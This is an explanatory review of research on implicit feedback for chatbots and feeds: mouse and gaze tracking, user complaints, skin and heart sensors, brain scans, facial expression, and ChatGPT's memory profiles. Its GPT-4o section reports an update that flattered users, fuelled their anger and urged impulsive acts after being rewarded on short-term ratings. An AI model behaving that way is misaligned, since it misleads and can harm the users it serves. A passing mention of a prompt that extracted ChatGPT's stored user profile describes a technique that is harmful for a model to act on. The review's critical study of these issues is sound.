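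Clicks can't make up for the missing ratings. Chatbots often provide no links, people seldom follow the ones they get, and it isn't clear what a click would reveal about the answer. Mouse movements are far more plentiful, because a website can record them whenever someone reads an answer on a computer. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested whether mouse movements and gaze reveal which answers people prefer. They call their dataset IFLLM, short for "implicit feedback for large language models". They are a different team from the one that studied YouTube Shorts.

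### Recording how people read answers

The researchers recruited 83 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. Each participant picked topics that they had probably heard of but didn't know well, and asked at least three questions about each. In the main version of the task, two chatbots answered every question side by side, and participants had to choose the answer they preferred before asking the next question. About ten times a second, the researchers recorded the position of the participant's mouse and used their webcam to estimate where they were looking.

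The researchers removed 24 people after checking participants' summaries of their conversations, which left 59. The main analysis used 695 paired comparisons. Only 27 people did 80% of the tasks, so the results depend heavily on their habits.

The researchers turned each recording into features, such as how long the mouse or gaze stayed on each answer, its average position in the text, and the furthest character it reached. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many simple decision trees, to predict the preferred answer. Measures of time were among the most useful features. The top mouse and gaze features also mattered more than answer length, which is usually a strong predictor in reward models. People were more likely to prefer an answer if they had read further into it. Adding information about which chatbot wrote each answer didn't improve the predictions.

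### Predicting the preferred answer

Guessing would pick the preferred answer 50% of the time. Reward models that used only the text of the question and answers picked it about 55% of the time, and the forest with mouse and gaze data picked it 64% of the time.

Text predicted participants' preferences poorly, partly because the study used good chatbots and topics that participants knew little about, so few answers contained mistakes they would notice. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no training on these comparisons, picked the preferred answer only 53% of the time.

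The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features from a larger set using all 695 comparisons, including the ones they later used for testing. They may have kept some features only because those features happened to fit the test data. With the full set, accuracy was 61%. Dropping useless features can also improve a model's accuracy on new data, so the true figure may lie between 61% and 64%.

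Two other choices could have inflated the random forest's results. Some features covered the whole recording, including the time when participants were marking their preference, when mouse movement is hardly a passive signal. The researchers also appear to have split their data by comparison rather than by person. If so, the forest could have learned the habits of the most active participants and then been tested on the same people.

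In another version of the task, closer to ordinary chatbot use, participants saw only one answer at a time. The forest predicted whether they preferred each answer to the previous one with 63% accuracy, based on 248 comparisons. But it explained only about 5% of the variation in the scores from 1 to 5 that participants gave single answers. Participants rarely changed their scores within a session, which left little to predict. Still, Joachims and colleagues found a similar pattern in clicks on search results, which were better evidence that people preferred one result to another than that a result was good.

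### The most accurate model and the largest improvement

Chang and colleagues next tested whether better predictions lead to better chatbots. They took eight small language models and trained each one on the preferences that a reward model had predicted, using a form of direct preference optimization. GPT-4.1 mini then scored the models' answers to 300 questions from 1 to 10, with and without this training:

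| Source of the preferences | Accuracy | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Participants' own choices | – | 0.11 |

In their abstract, the researchers report that implicit feedback raised accuracy from 55% to 64% and nearly tripled the improvement in answers, but these two results come from different models. The most accurate model, which used both mouse and gaze data, increased the improvement only from 0.12 to 0.19. The model that used mouse data without gaze data increased it to 0.35.

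Chang and colleagues suspect that the combined model picked up noise from the webcam data. That is plausible, but they tried several models, so the best result may be partly luck. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, which makes the mouse-only model's lead over text alone fairly secure and its lead over the combined model less so. The mouse-only model did better than text alone for six of the eight language models. It also made answers about 11% shorter on average, so longer answers don't explain its higher scores.

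Training on what participants said they preferred improved the answers by only 0.11, but a difference in training method could explain the whole gap. For the preferences predicted from mouse movements, the researchers used a version of the method that gives more weight to predictions the reward model is confident about. Participants hadn't said how confident they were in their choices, so the researchers used a more basic version for those. The results therefore don't show whether chatbots learn more from people's mouse movements than from their stated preferences.

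It would also be strange if mouse movement were a better guide to people's choices than the choices themselves, since the mouse-only forest learned from those choices and still got 37% of them wrong. A fairer test would have participants say whether each preference was slight or clear, as the MultiPref annotators did, and then train on both sources in the same way.

The scores also came from an AI model rather than from the people whose preferences the mouse movements were supposed to reveal. Chang and colleagues checked the scores against human ratings for only 30 questions and one of the eight language models, with two people rating each answer. These raters favoured the answers that came from training on mouse and gaze over those from training on text alone. They didn't rate the mouse-only version, which had produced the gain of 0.35.

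Even this small check by human raters is hard to interpret, and it does little to confirm GPT-4.1 mini's scores. The researchers report the overall human result for text alone as −0.41 in one place and −0.05 in another. For the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini also ranked the two versions in the opposite order from the human raters. Across all 300 questions, it gave text alone a gain of 0.54 and mouse and gaze a gain of 0.38.

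A reward model that needs mouse data also can't score an answer until someone has read it. Developers typically use a reward model to score large numbers of new answers during training, so with this one they would have to show each new batch to people first.

### Why scrolling makes the mouse informative

In the experiment, each answer appeared in its own box. To read an answer that didn't fit, participants had to move the mouse into the box and scroll. The position of the mouse therefore showed which answer they were reading and roughly how far they had got. Mouse and gaze positions were strongly correlated for medium and long answers, but only weakly for short ones, which people could read without touching the mouse. A forest trained only on short answers relied much more on gaze.

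So mouse movement is largely a substitute for reading time, and it has the same weaknesses. These may have mattered less in the experiment than in ordinary use, because participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and compare the answers.

The signal also depends on the design of the page. When two answers sit in boxes that scroll separately, scrolling shows which one has the user's attention, but in a chatbot where the whole conversation scrolls together, it shows only that the user is still reading. Phones have no mouse, so developers would have to record scrolling directly.

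Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Through Their Eyes*, found a much closer link between attention and choice when people picked from 15 film posters. In more than 90% of 575 sessions, the person chose one of the two films they had looked at and pointed to with the mouse for longest. But people had to move the mouse to a film to click on it, so some of this pointing was part of the act of choosing.

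### Eye-tracking in the laboratory

Chang and colleagues suggest that reading time is useful because people spend longer on answers they like. An experiment with better equipment seems to point the other way. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used a laboratory eye tracker to record 24 people as they read pairs of chatbot answers, one after the other. People spent slightly more time per word on the rejected answers, by about 0.2 standard deviations. If such differences follow a bell curve, the rejected answer got more time per word in about 58% of pairs.

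Both findings could be right. The preferred answers in the laboratory were longer, so they may have taken more time in total even though people spent less time on each word. A reader may also read more of an answer she likes but slow down when a sentence confuses her. However, the labels "preferred" and "rejected" came from the dataset that supplied the answers, not from the 24 readers, so the laboratory result doesn't show how people read answers that they themselves disliked.

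Other researchers have studied gaze with pictures, which people can compare without reading. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 30 people as each made 60 choices between two AI-generated pictures. People looked at both pictures about equally until roughly a second before they pressed a key, when their gaze shifted towards the one they were about to choose. Their last look alone predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, but this has little practical use because the person is about to answer anyway. Without the last look, gaze predicted 68% of choices. The researchers tested their models on people whose data they hadn't used for training, so this figure doesn't depend on knowing anyone's habits.

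Gaze could be more useful for estimating how sure people are. Participants who were unsure looked back and forth between the pictures more often. The number of switches distinguished confident from less confident choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for the time taken to choose and 55% for always guessing the more common category. Gaze might therefore be better than response time for identifying doubtful choices that a developer wants to discount. However, the ground truth in this test was the participants' own confidence reports, which they gave with a single key press, and this is simpler than tracking their eyes.

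Some reward models use predicted gaze instead of recording people's eyes as they read the answers. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, used software that predicts from a text how long a typical reader would look at each word. Adding these predictions to a reward model raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 70.2% on one set of chatbot answers and from 54.7% to 62.3% on another. These are the best results from several versions of the model. The predictions may help because they draw on how people read in general. This method avoids the privacy problem of watching users, but it infers nothing from a user's behaviour, so it can't show what a particular reader thought.

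### Complaints and corrections

Chatbot users also react in words. They may thank the chatbot, point out a mistake or ask for a shorter version. Developers can use these replies as ratings, even though users write them to get a better answer, not to rate the last one. A reply is a less passive signal than a mouse movement because the user chose to send it, and it can also explain what was wrong.

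In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 ChatGPT conversations for replies that showed satisfaction, such as praise and gratitude, or dissatisfaction, such as corrections and requests for revision. GPT-4 worked from a list of signs that earlier researchers had derived from conversations users had rated thumbs up or down, so even this method started from explicit feedback. It found signs in 12.8% of the conversations, and dissatisfaction was about two and a half times as common as satisfaction.

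This share isn't directly comparable with the 1–3% of users who press buttons, because it counts conversations rather than users. It also depends on what counts as feedback. Wang and colleagues, who used a version of the same data, found signals in about 17% of conversations, and they cite another study that found them in about 30%. Most conversations contain no such reply, since users can leave without giving one whether they are satisfied or have given up.

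Classifying the replies is also difficult. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, GPT-4's agreement with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.50 for dissatisfaction, the more common signal. Rephrasing is particularly ambiguous. Someone may rephrase a question because the answer was bad, the first question was unclear or the answer gave them a new idea.

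A complaint identifies a bad answer but doesn't provide a good one. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what the user seemed to want, then had a language model write a new answer to match. They paired this with an answer that ignored the user's wishes, and recorded the new answer as preferred even though the user never saw it. They built 20,281 pairs this way with GPT-4.

Training on these pairs improved three small chatbots, but so did training on pairs that GPT-4 had ranked without any user feedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a standard test in which an AI model compares answers, training with user feedback did better in five of six comparisons, usually by a small margin. The differences ranged from −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points.

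Wang and colleagues' method, DRIFT, uses complaints more directly. It treats the answer that annoyed the user as the worse one and a new answer, which the chatbot writes after seeing the complaint, as the better one. Nobody checks that the new answer is better. DRIFT raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a test based on real users' questions, from 55.1 to 58.4. Applying the same method to answers rated by GPT-4 raised the score to 59.3. The improvement may therefore come mainly from how DRIFT trains the model, and real complaints may add little that AI ratings couldn't provide.

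Users may also complain because they want something a developer shouldn't provide. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for unfiltered answers, which could encourage harmful behaviour. They added an instruction that new answers should be safe, but concede that this isn't foolproof.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

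OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company made several changes at once, including adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and gave no results that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

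OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before release. In such tests it looks at thumb ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results seemed good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI trusted the positive signals from users and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

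Users rated answers deliberately, but a thumbs-up meant only that they liked the answer at that moment. Someone may enjoy an answer that calls her business plan brilliant, then feel differently about it after spending her savings on the plan. Khambatta and colleagues found a milder conflict of this kind in news reading, where the articles people enjoyed more were not the ones that left them feeling better off.

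More accurate mouse and gaze tracking wouldn't solve this problem. Chang and colleagues trained their forest to predict which answer people preferred straight after reading, which is also what OpenAI's side-by-side tests measure. Even a forest that made no mistakes would predict a preference for flattery whenever readers preferred it. Complaints are unlikely to help much either, since people who enjoy an answer have little reason to complain about it. To learn whether users still value the advice a month later, a company would have to ask them again or track what happened to them.

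## Skin conductance, heart rate and facial expression

Mouse movements and gaze show what people attend to, which includes things they dislike. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure feelings more directly, from the skin, the pulse, the face and the brain. Psychologists often describe a feeling by its arousal (how activated the person is) and its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is). Fear and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. An app choosing the next video mainly needs to know the valence.

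### What each sensor measures

A skin-conductance sensor passes a small current through the skin, which conducts better when the sweat glands are active. In *Beyond Self-Report*, Bell, Vogt and colleagues (2018) explain that the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for fight or flight, controls these glands. The signal has a slowly changing background level and brief peaks in response to particular events. In *Exploring the Underlying Emotional Models in Emotion Recognition Systems with Electrodermal Activity*, D'Amelio, Galán and colleagues note that sweat mainly cools the body, but the glands on the palms and soles also respond to strong emotion, pleasant or unpleasant.

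Heart rate is harder to interpret because two systems control it. Arousal speeds the heart up, but paying attention to something new slows it down. In one experiment that Bell and colleagues describe, well-loved brand logos slowed people's hearts for longer than advertisements for disliked brands, but skin conductance did not change significantly.

Facial sensors come closest to measuring valence. Software can analyse video of a face, or electrodes can record activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning, even when the movement is too small to see. But electrodes can't distinguish a real smile from a fake one, and they pick up muscle activity caused by speech and fatigue.

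The body shows arousal more clearly than valence because the sympathetic system prepares it for action whether the person is frightened or thrilled. If a wristband records a jump in skin conductance while the woman watches the bread video, she may love the loaf, have seen the baker cut a finger, or have just climbed a flight of stairs. Heat, humidity, caffeine, nicotine, medication and the time of day also affect the signal. The sensor might show that she hadn't dozed off, which watch time can't, but it doesn't show that she enjoyed the clip, let alone that she wants another video.

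Studies of web search have linked heart rate to different states. *SenseSeek Dataset* (Ji, Hettiachchi and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that associated heart rate with frustration and skin conductance with interest, and another that linked heart rate closely to interest.

### Nineteen datasets of skin conductance and pulse

The broadest test of wearable sensors is *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which compared 16 model designs on 19 public datasets of skin conductance and pulse. The designs ranged from simple decision trees to a model trained to match body signals with written descriptions of feelings. *FEEL* divided the recordings by high or low arousal and by positive or negative valence, and tested each model on people whose data was not used to train it.

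Their main score, F1, combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and equals 1 only if both are perfect. The table shows averages, calculated from their results, of the best score in each dataset using skin conductance alone:

| Setting | Datasets | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 11 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Semi-realistic tasks, such as job interviews | 3 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
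| Daily life | 4 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Scores on the remaining dataset, which mixed laboratory tasks with working from home, were 0.88 for arousal and 0.71 for valence. In daily life, valence scores ranged from 0.30 in a diary study of 11 people with alcohol use disorders to 0.87 in a five-day study of 88 people.

These scores look less impressive when compared with guessing. A program that always guesses "high arousal" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the base rate *b*, the share of recordings that are high in arousal, so its F1 is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). It scores 0.67 if *b* is 50%, slightly more than the laboratory average, and 0.73 if *b* is about 57%, which matches the daily-life average. Singh and colleagues list their F1 scores without the base rates, so the scores alone don't show how much the sensors contributed. The sensors compare better with guessing if each score is an average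 of the F1 scores for both classes, such as high and low arousal. Always guessing the same class would then score only 0.33 on evenly split data, and tossing a coin would score 0.5.

The averages also overstate performance because they use the best of 16 model designs for each dataset, and some of those designs probably came first by chance.

High scores may also reflect physical exertion, as in the flight of stairs example, rather than emotion. In one of the semi-realistic datasets, 15 people lifted a chair, greeted someone, gesticulated, jumped, walked and ran, and the arousal and valence labels were assigned according to the task. The best skin-conductance model scored 0.77 for arousal and 0.82 for valence, but it may simply have distinguished running from greeting someone.

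Arousal scores were higher than valence scores in eight datasets, lower in nine and tied in two, although they should be consistently higher if the skin reveals arousal better than valence. One likely reason is that arousal and valence change together in many experiments. A public-speaking test makes people both tense and unhappy, so a model that detects only tension will usually get the valence right. The same model would make mistakes about valence with people who were excited and happy.

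Singh and colleagues also tried to separate four states: pleasant excitement, unpleasant excitement, pleasant calm and unpleasant calm. F1 ranged from 0.27 to 0.99. One of the lowest-scoring datasets recorded 48 people watching videos, the situation closest to a video feed. The researchers suggest that the videos may not have aroused people enough to produce distinct responses.

D'Amelio and colleagues compared arousal and valence more directly. They collected 76 pairs of models from 12 studies, with one model in each pair predicting arousal from skin conductance and the other predicting valence. The arousal models were more accurate by 3.56 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.30 to 5.47. They had registered this prediction in advance, which makes the result more convincing. However, many pairs came from the same studies, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

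A gap of under four points is smaller than we might expect from the theory, but the same mixing of tension and unpleasantness could have helped the valence models here. The gap was widest where average accuracy was lowest, which may mean that some valence models were barely better than chance while the corresponding arousal models had learned something.

### Testing a model on another group's data

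A model is more useful if it works on people and devices it wasn't trained on. Singh and colleagues report several encouraging results. Models trained on experts' labels scored up to 0.72 on datasets labelled by stimulus and 0.76 on those labelled by self-report. Models trained on laboratory equipment scored up to 0.73 on a common research wristband and 0.81 on a custom-made one. These results suggest that some signal patterns carry over between devices and settings.

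The labels determined what the models learned to predict. With stimulus labels, a researcher might play a funny film and mark everyone who watched it as pleased, including those who didn't find it funny. With expert labels, trained observers judge people's feelings from their behaviour and what they report. Only self-reports record how each person said they felt. When models trained on stimulus labels were used to predict self-reports, the best score was 0.63. This is the most relevant result for an app meant to detect how a viewer feels, and it is lower than the scores the researchers highlight.

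Some comparisons also rely on few datasets. All the expert labels came from one study of 38 people in online job interviews, and only one study used the custom wristband. On that wristband's data, models trained on data from the research wristband scored up to 0.82, those trained on data from laboratory equipment scored 0.81, and a model trained on none of the 19 datasets scored 0.83. These similar scores may mean that the emotional patterns are universal, but a program that always guessed the same class would also score 0.82 if 70% of the data belonged to that class.

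The models trained on daily-life data scored up to 0.79 on laboratory data but only 0.49 on other daily-life data. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the researchers tested fewer kinds of model within each group than between groups. Daily life also varies more than a laboratory.

Missing information makes it hard to tell why some studies do better than others. *Wearable-Based Emotion Recognition Using Electrocardiogram and Galvanic Skin Response and Instrumentation Audit* reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and examined the datasets they commonly used. Details such as electrode position, signal quality and calibration were often missing, so a high score could reflect a better sensor or a better model. About half of the 99 studies that D'Amelio and colleagues reviewed either didn't use a questionnaire about feelings or didn't specify one.

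Body sensors also have to add something to the data apps already collect. Ji and colleagues cite a study of social media use in which behaviour was a better indicator of emotion than physiological signals. In another study they cite, adding physiological data to dwell time significantly improved predictions of what people were trying to do in a search. This suggests that body signals may work better alongside behavioural data than in place of it.

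### Skin responses to preferred products

Some experiments have tested preference instead of emotion. *Analysis of skin conductance response during evaluation of preferences for cosmetic products* (Ohira and Hirao, 2015) measured the skin conductance of 33 Japanese women as they compared four sun-protection emulsions. Each woman saw a picture of two products and then a picture of one of them alone for eight seconds. If she preferred that product, she pressed a button when a signal appeared; otherwise, she did nothing.

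Before the signal, the women's skin responded more strongly on average to products they preferred. The same women repeated the experiment about a year later, with the same result. If the differences between women followed a bell curve, the size of the effect implies that about two-thirds of them responded more strongly to preferred products and the rest responded less strongly.

This is good evidence of a link between skin conductance and preference in this task, because a second test also found it. But a woman who preferred the product was also getting ready to press a button, and preparing to move can raise skin conductance. Ohira and Hirao acknowledge this problem but reply that skin responses also correlated with how often each woman preferred each product. This wouldn't rule out an effect of preparing to press the button, since she pressed it more often for the products she preferred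 more often. The correlation was also statistically significant only in the first year. For the second year they report a *p*-value of 0.07, but their *t*-value (1.14) would give about 0.26. Hirao worked for the cosmetics company Shiseido, although the authors declared no conflict of interest.

The researchers compared each year's skin responses with choices from the same session and never used the first year's responses to predict the second year's choices. The experiment therefore doesn't show that skin conductance can predict a consumer's choice a year later, although Bell and colleagues suggest it does.

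Ohira and Hirao also cite an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which people's skin responded more to brand names they disliked. They suggest that whether liking or disliking produces the stronger response depends on the task. Participants in the earlier experiment rated one brand at a time, whereas the women had to choose between two products. An app would therefore need data on what its user was doing to classify a strong response as liking or disliking.

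Bell and colleagues describe other experiments that support using skin conductance. In one, people saw two nearly identical advertisements for a skincare product, and the one with an extra hand gesture produced higher skin conductance. In an earlier study, that version had led more people to choose the product, though viewers reported noticing no difference between the two. In another experiment, people rated several styles of packaging and then chose a product. Both their ratings and their skin conductance predicted whether they chose the most popular style, but only skin conductance predicted whether they chose the others. These experiments suggest that skin conductance can reveal influences that people can't report. However, they were controlled comparisons, in which the researchers knew what caused the response.

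### Gaze and ratings of three drinks

A measure can agree with people's answers on average and still be unreliable for individuals. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Eye Tracking and Self-Report for Sensory–Emotion Evaluation*, asked 24 students trained in food tasting to rate three drinks made from red beans and coix seed. As they chose numbers on a nine-point scale, an eye tracker recorded which number they looked at longest.

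Gaze and ratings gave the same ranking of the three drinks, and the two scores were strongly correlated. But the 95% range of differences between individual scores ran from about two points below to two and a half points above, which on a nine-point scale could turn a lukewarm rating into a favourable one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that gaze can complement ratings but can't replace them.

Even the agreement for the group is weak evidence about passive sensing. The eye tracker recorded how people looked at the rating scale, not at the drinks, and the scale was there only because people were asked a question. People also tend to look at a number before they click on it. Their ratings of the drinks' taste and appearance were more closely related to how much they liked the drinks than the gaze scores were.

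### Forecasting a market from brain scans

Brain scans have produced some of the strongest evidence that the body can reveal something that choices don't, but this evidence is about groups. In *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017), 30 people decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website while a scanner measured their brain activity. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small region involved in anticipating rewards, forecast which projects would get funded online weeks later. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps people weigh up considerations, predicted the participants' own choices but not which projects got funded online.

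Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, reused brain scans from this study and from one about online videos. They recruited new internet users to judge the same 36 film projects or 32 videos, then tried to forecast how popular each one would be:

| | Film projects | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned people in the analysis | 32 | 33 |
| Internet users | 2,956 | 992 |
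| Variation explained by scanned people's choices | 10% | 0.5% |
| Variation explained by their brain activity | 25% | 22% |
| Variation explained by both | 31% | 23% |

The scanned people's choices didn't significantly forecast the internet users' choices in either experiment, but activity in the nucleus accumbens did. The researchers then looked separately at the quarter of internet users most like the scanned people in age, education and other characteristics. For film projects, the scanned people's choices did forecast this group's choices. Brain activity forecast choices about equally well for the most and least similar groups.

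Genevsky and colleagues explain this by dividing a project's value to each person into a part shared by everyone and a part that depends on personal taste. Suppose a film has a shared appeal of +1, and personal taste adds or subtracts up to 3. Across thousands of people the personal parts roughly cancel out, so the shared appeal determines how popular the film is. In a group of 30 they may not, particularly if the group is unusual. A measure of the shared part can therefore forecast a market better than the group's own choices. Consistent with this, responses in the nucleus accumbens were more alike across people than those in the medial prefrontal cortex.

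For the same reason, the method suits a film studio better than a personal feed. Someone whose own taste subtracts 3 from the film's shared appeal of 1 won't want to watch it, however popular it is. A feed has to account for personal taste, which this kind of forecast leaves out. Activity in the nucleus accumbens did help predict the scanned people's own choices in the 2017 experiment, but few people would agree to a brain scan to get better recommendations.

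The forecasts also leave about three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and the estimates are uncertain because they come from only 36 projects and 32 videos. The internet users' choices were answers to simple questions, so anyone who wanted to know them could have asked. However, those answers correlated only weakly with how the projects and videos had done in the real world (0.12 and 0.24), so asking thousands of people online wasn't a good way to forecast these markets either.

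A larger analysis, *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2025), supports the general finding. It combined 16 brain-scan datasets with 572 people and 739 messages, including advertisements and health campaigns. Brain activity gave information about how well messages worked on large audiences that the scanned people's own reports did not. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick* describes the effects as small and says that activity in emotion-related regions was associated with how large audiences responded but didn't predict how the scanned people responded.

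Research that links brain activity to differences between individuals has a weaker record. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 such studies. Of these, 96% reported at least one significant link, but only 2.3% reported one that the researchers had specified in advance. Anyone inferring personal preferences from brain activity would face the same difficulty, although these studies didn't forecast markets.

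### Reading feelings from faces

Companies have sold software that claims to recognise emotions from video of a face. Microsoft, for example, once advertised a service that detected anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and described the expressions as universal. A review by five researchers became a turning point in the debate over such claims. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined the evidence on six common emotions and found that people do smile when happy or scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they identified three problems with working backwards from a face to a feeling:

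- People who feel the same emotion don't reliably make the same face.
- The same face can accompany different emotions, or none. Someone may scowl because she is concentrating.
- Researchers haven't sufficiently studied how culture and context change expressions.

Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* gives the example of a close-up of a woman's face that is misleading until the reader learns that it shows Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

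Defenders of basic emotion theory, the older view, accept that expressions vary but argue that each emotion has a core expression, which people may suppress or modify to suit the situation. Even if they are right, the theory is little help to software that has only the modified face to analyse.

Researchers still disagree about how strongly emotions are linked to facial expressions. In 2021 Durán and Fernández-Dols combined earlier studies and concluded that there was no meaningful association between emotions and the predicted expressions. In *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) calculated from the same results that the association was as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. They also objected that the analysis had excluded studies comparing the same person at different moments. The theoretical dispute is also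 unresolved. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) respond to an attempt to reconcile the two sides.

Witkower and colleagues give a good reason not to dismiss faces, but guesses based on a real association between expressions and enjoyment can still be poor. Suppose a viewer enjoys 20% of the videos she sees, and smiles at 40% of those and 10% of the others. She is four times as likely to smile at a video she enjoys as at one she doesn't. Yet out of 100 videos, she smiles at eight that she enjoys and eight that she doesn't. Treating every smile as a sign of enjoyment would give 50% precision and 40% recall.

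Faces may be particularly weak evidence of liking. In an orange juice experiment that Bell and colleagues describe, researchers asked young adults to make a face that showed their opinion of each juice, and software predicted their ratings well. When the researchers filmed people secretly and gave no such instruction, the software still recognised negative reactions but not positive ones, perhaps because natural signs of pleasure are subtle. Only the secret recordings tested a passive signal, because a face that someone makes on request is explicit feedback.

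AI models that can also take in speech and surroundings might avoid some mistakes, such as misreading Williams's face in victory. To show that these models can infer feelings, researchers would have to compare the models' guesses with what the people themselves say they feel, because observers looking at the same face may make the same mistake.

### People who cannot report their feelings

Most adults can be asked what they want, so the alternative to a sensor is to ask them. A baby or someone with advanced dementia may not be able to answer, and the alternative is then a guess by a parent or carer. Bell and colleagues say physiological measures may be useful for groups such as children who can't put their reactions into words. A signal too unreliable for choosing an adult's videos might still be worth having if it improves on the parent's or carer's guess.

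Arousal alone could also be useful here. If the skin conductance of a man who can't speak rises sharply during a bath, his carer can check whether the water is too hot, something is hurting him or he is enjoying himself. The sensor only has to alert the carer to the change, and the carer can work out from the situation whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. A false alarm usually does little harm, though a carer who relied on the sensor might miss distress it didn't detect.

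The existing accuracy figures may not apply to older or ill people. D'Amelio and colleagues excluded studies of clinical groups, and the average age of participants was 28 in the studies that reported it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis didn't account for health. Medication affects both skin conductance and heart rate, and age and fitness also affect heart rate, so an older patient's signals may differ from a student's for reasons unrelated to emotion. An illness that stiffens the face may make someone look indifferent when she is enjoying herself.

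Such errors are also harder to discover, because the person can't correct them. Researchers would need other evidence, such as whether she repeatedly reaches for one kind of music, or whether several people who know her well independently agree about her mood. They could then measure whether adding a sensor helps carers predict what she will accept or refuse. They should compare her readings with her own baseline, since her resting heart rate or skin conductance may be unusual.

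Someone who can't speak or describe her feelings may still be able to answer by pointing to one of two pictures or pushing a plate away. Even where the law allows emotion recognition, carers should try such methods before relying on a sensor, because they let her express a preference directly.

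## Chatbots that build a profile of the user

Chatbots can learn about their users without sensors, because people describe themselves while asking for things. A woman who asks ChatGPT for a nut-free birthday cake recipe may add that her son is about to turn six. She mentions his age to get a better recipe, but the software can store it and use it months later when she asks about holidays, which makes her request a passive signal as well.

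### What ChatGPT stores and what users can delete

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 as a list of "saved memories", short notes such as "User is learning Python". The model writes a note during a conversation, and the software adds the notes to the text the model receives in later conversations. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, says that in April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that picks out what to remember from past chats. A more capable version now keeps a running summary of each user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that by September this summary had replaced the list of notes as the default.

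According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches these sources only when they seem likely to help with an answer. It can also add remembered details to a web search, such as a user's diet when they look for a restaurant.

OpenAI's announcement illustrates the effect with a request to plan a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggested a standard tour with meals at hawker centres, the city's food markets. With memory, it used preferences that the request had not mentioned. It built the trip around wildlife photography and air conditioning, and advised against hawker centres on the first night because the user disliked cramped seating.

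Users can remove what ChatGPT remembers, but the same fact may be in several places:

| Action | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a chat | The chat goes | Any saved note made from it |
| Deleting a saved note | ChatGPT stops using the note | The original chat, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Choosing "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the fact less | The chat, file or email it came from |
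| Turning off the use of chat history | OpenAI deletes what it derived from past chats within 30 days | The chats and the saved notes |

A temporary chat creates no memories, though it can use existing ones unless the user opts out at the start.

Users have a harder time finding out what ChatGPT remembers. They can read and correct its summary, but OpenAI says this may omit details, including some that are "unsuitable for the summary". A list of sources sometimes appears under an answer, but it may also be incomplete. In 2025 some users got a fuller view by asking ChatGPT for it. In *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, Schneier (2025) passes on a prompt that made ChatGPT print its profile of a user, under headings such as "Helpful User Insights".

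Other chatbots also keep profiles. A user who requested his data from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told readers of The Local Stack that the data included a file describing his new job and "a significant life transition point".

### The study behind the 96% figure

*ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (Werdmuller, October 2026) quotes a Futurism report that ChatGPT had created 96% of its memories "unilaterally" and that 52% of them contained "psychological insights" about users. The figures come from a study published that February.

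For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, through a website for paid research. The participants obtained their chats using their right of access under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them to the researchers. The study covers 80 of the 300 people whose 825,000 interactions Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. ChatGPT had stored a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of the 80.

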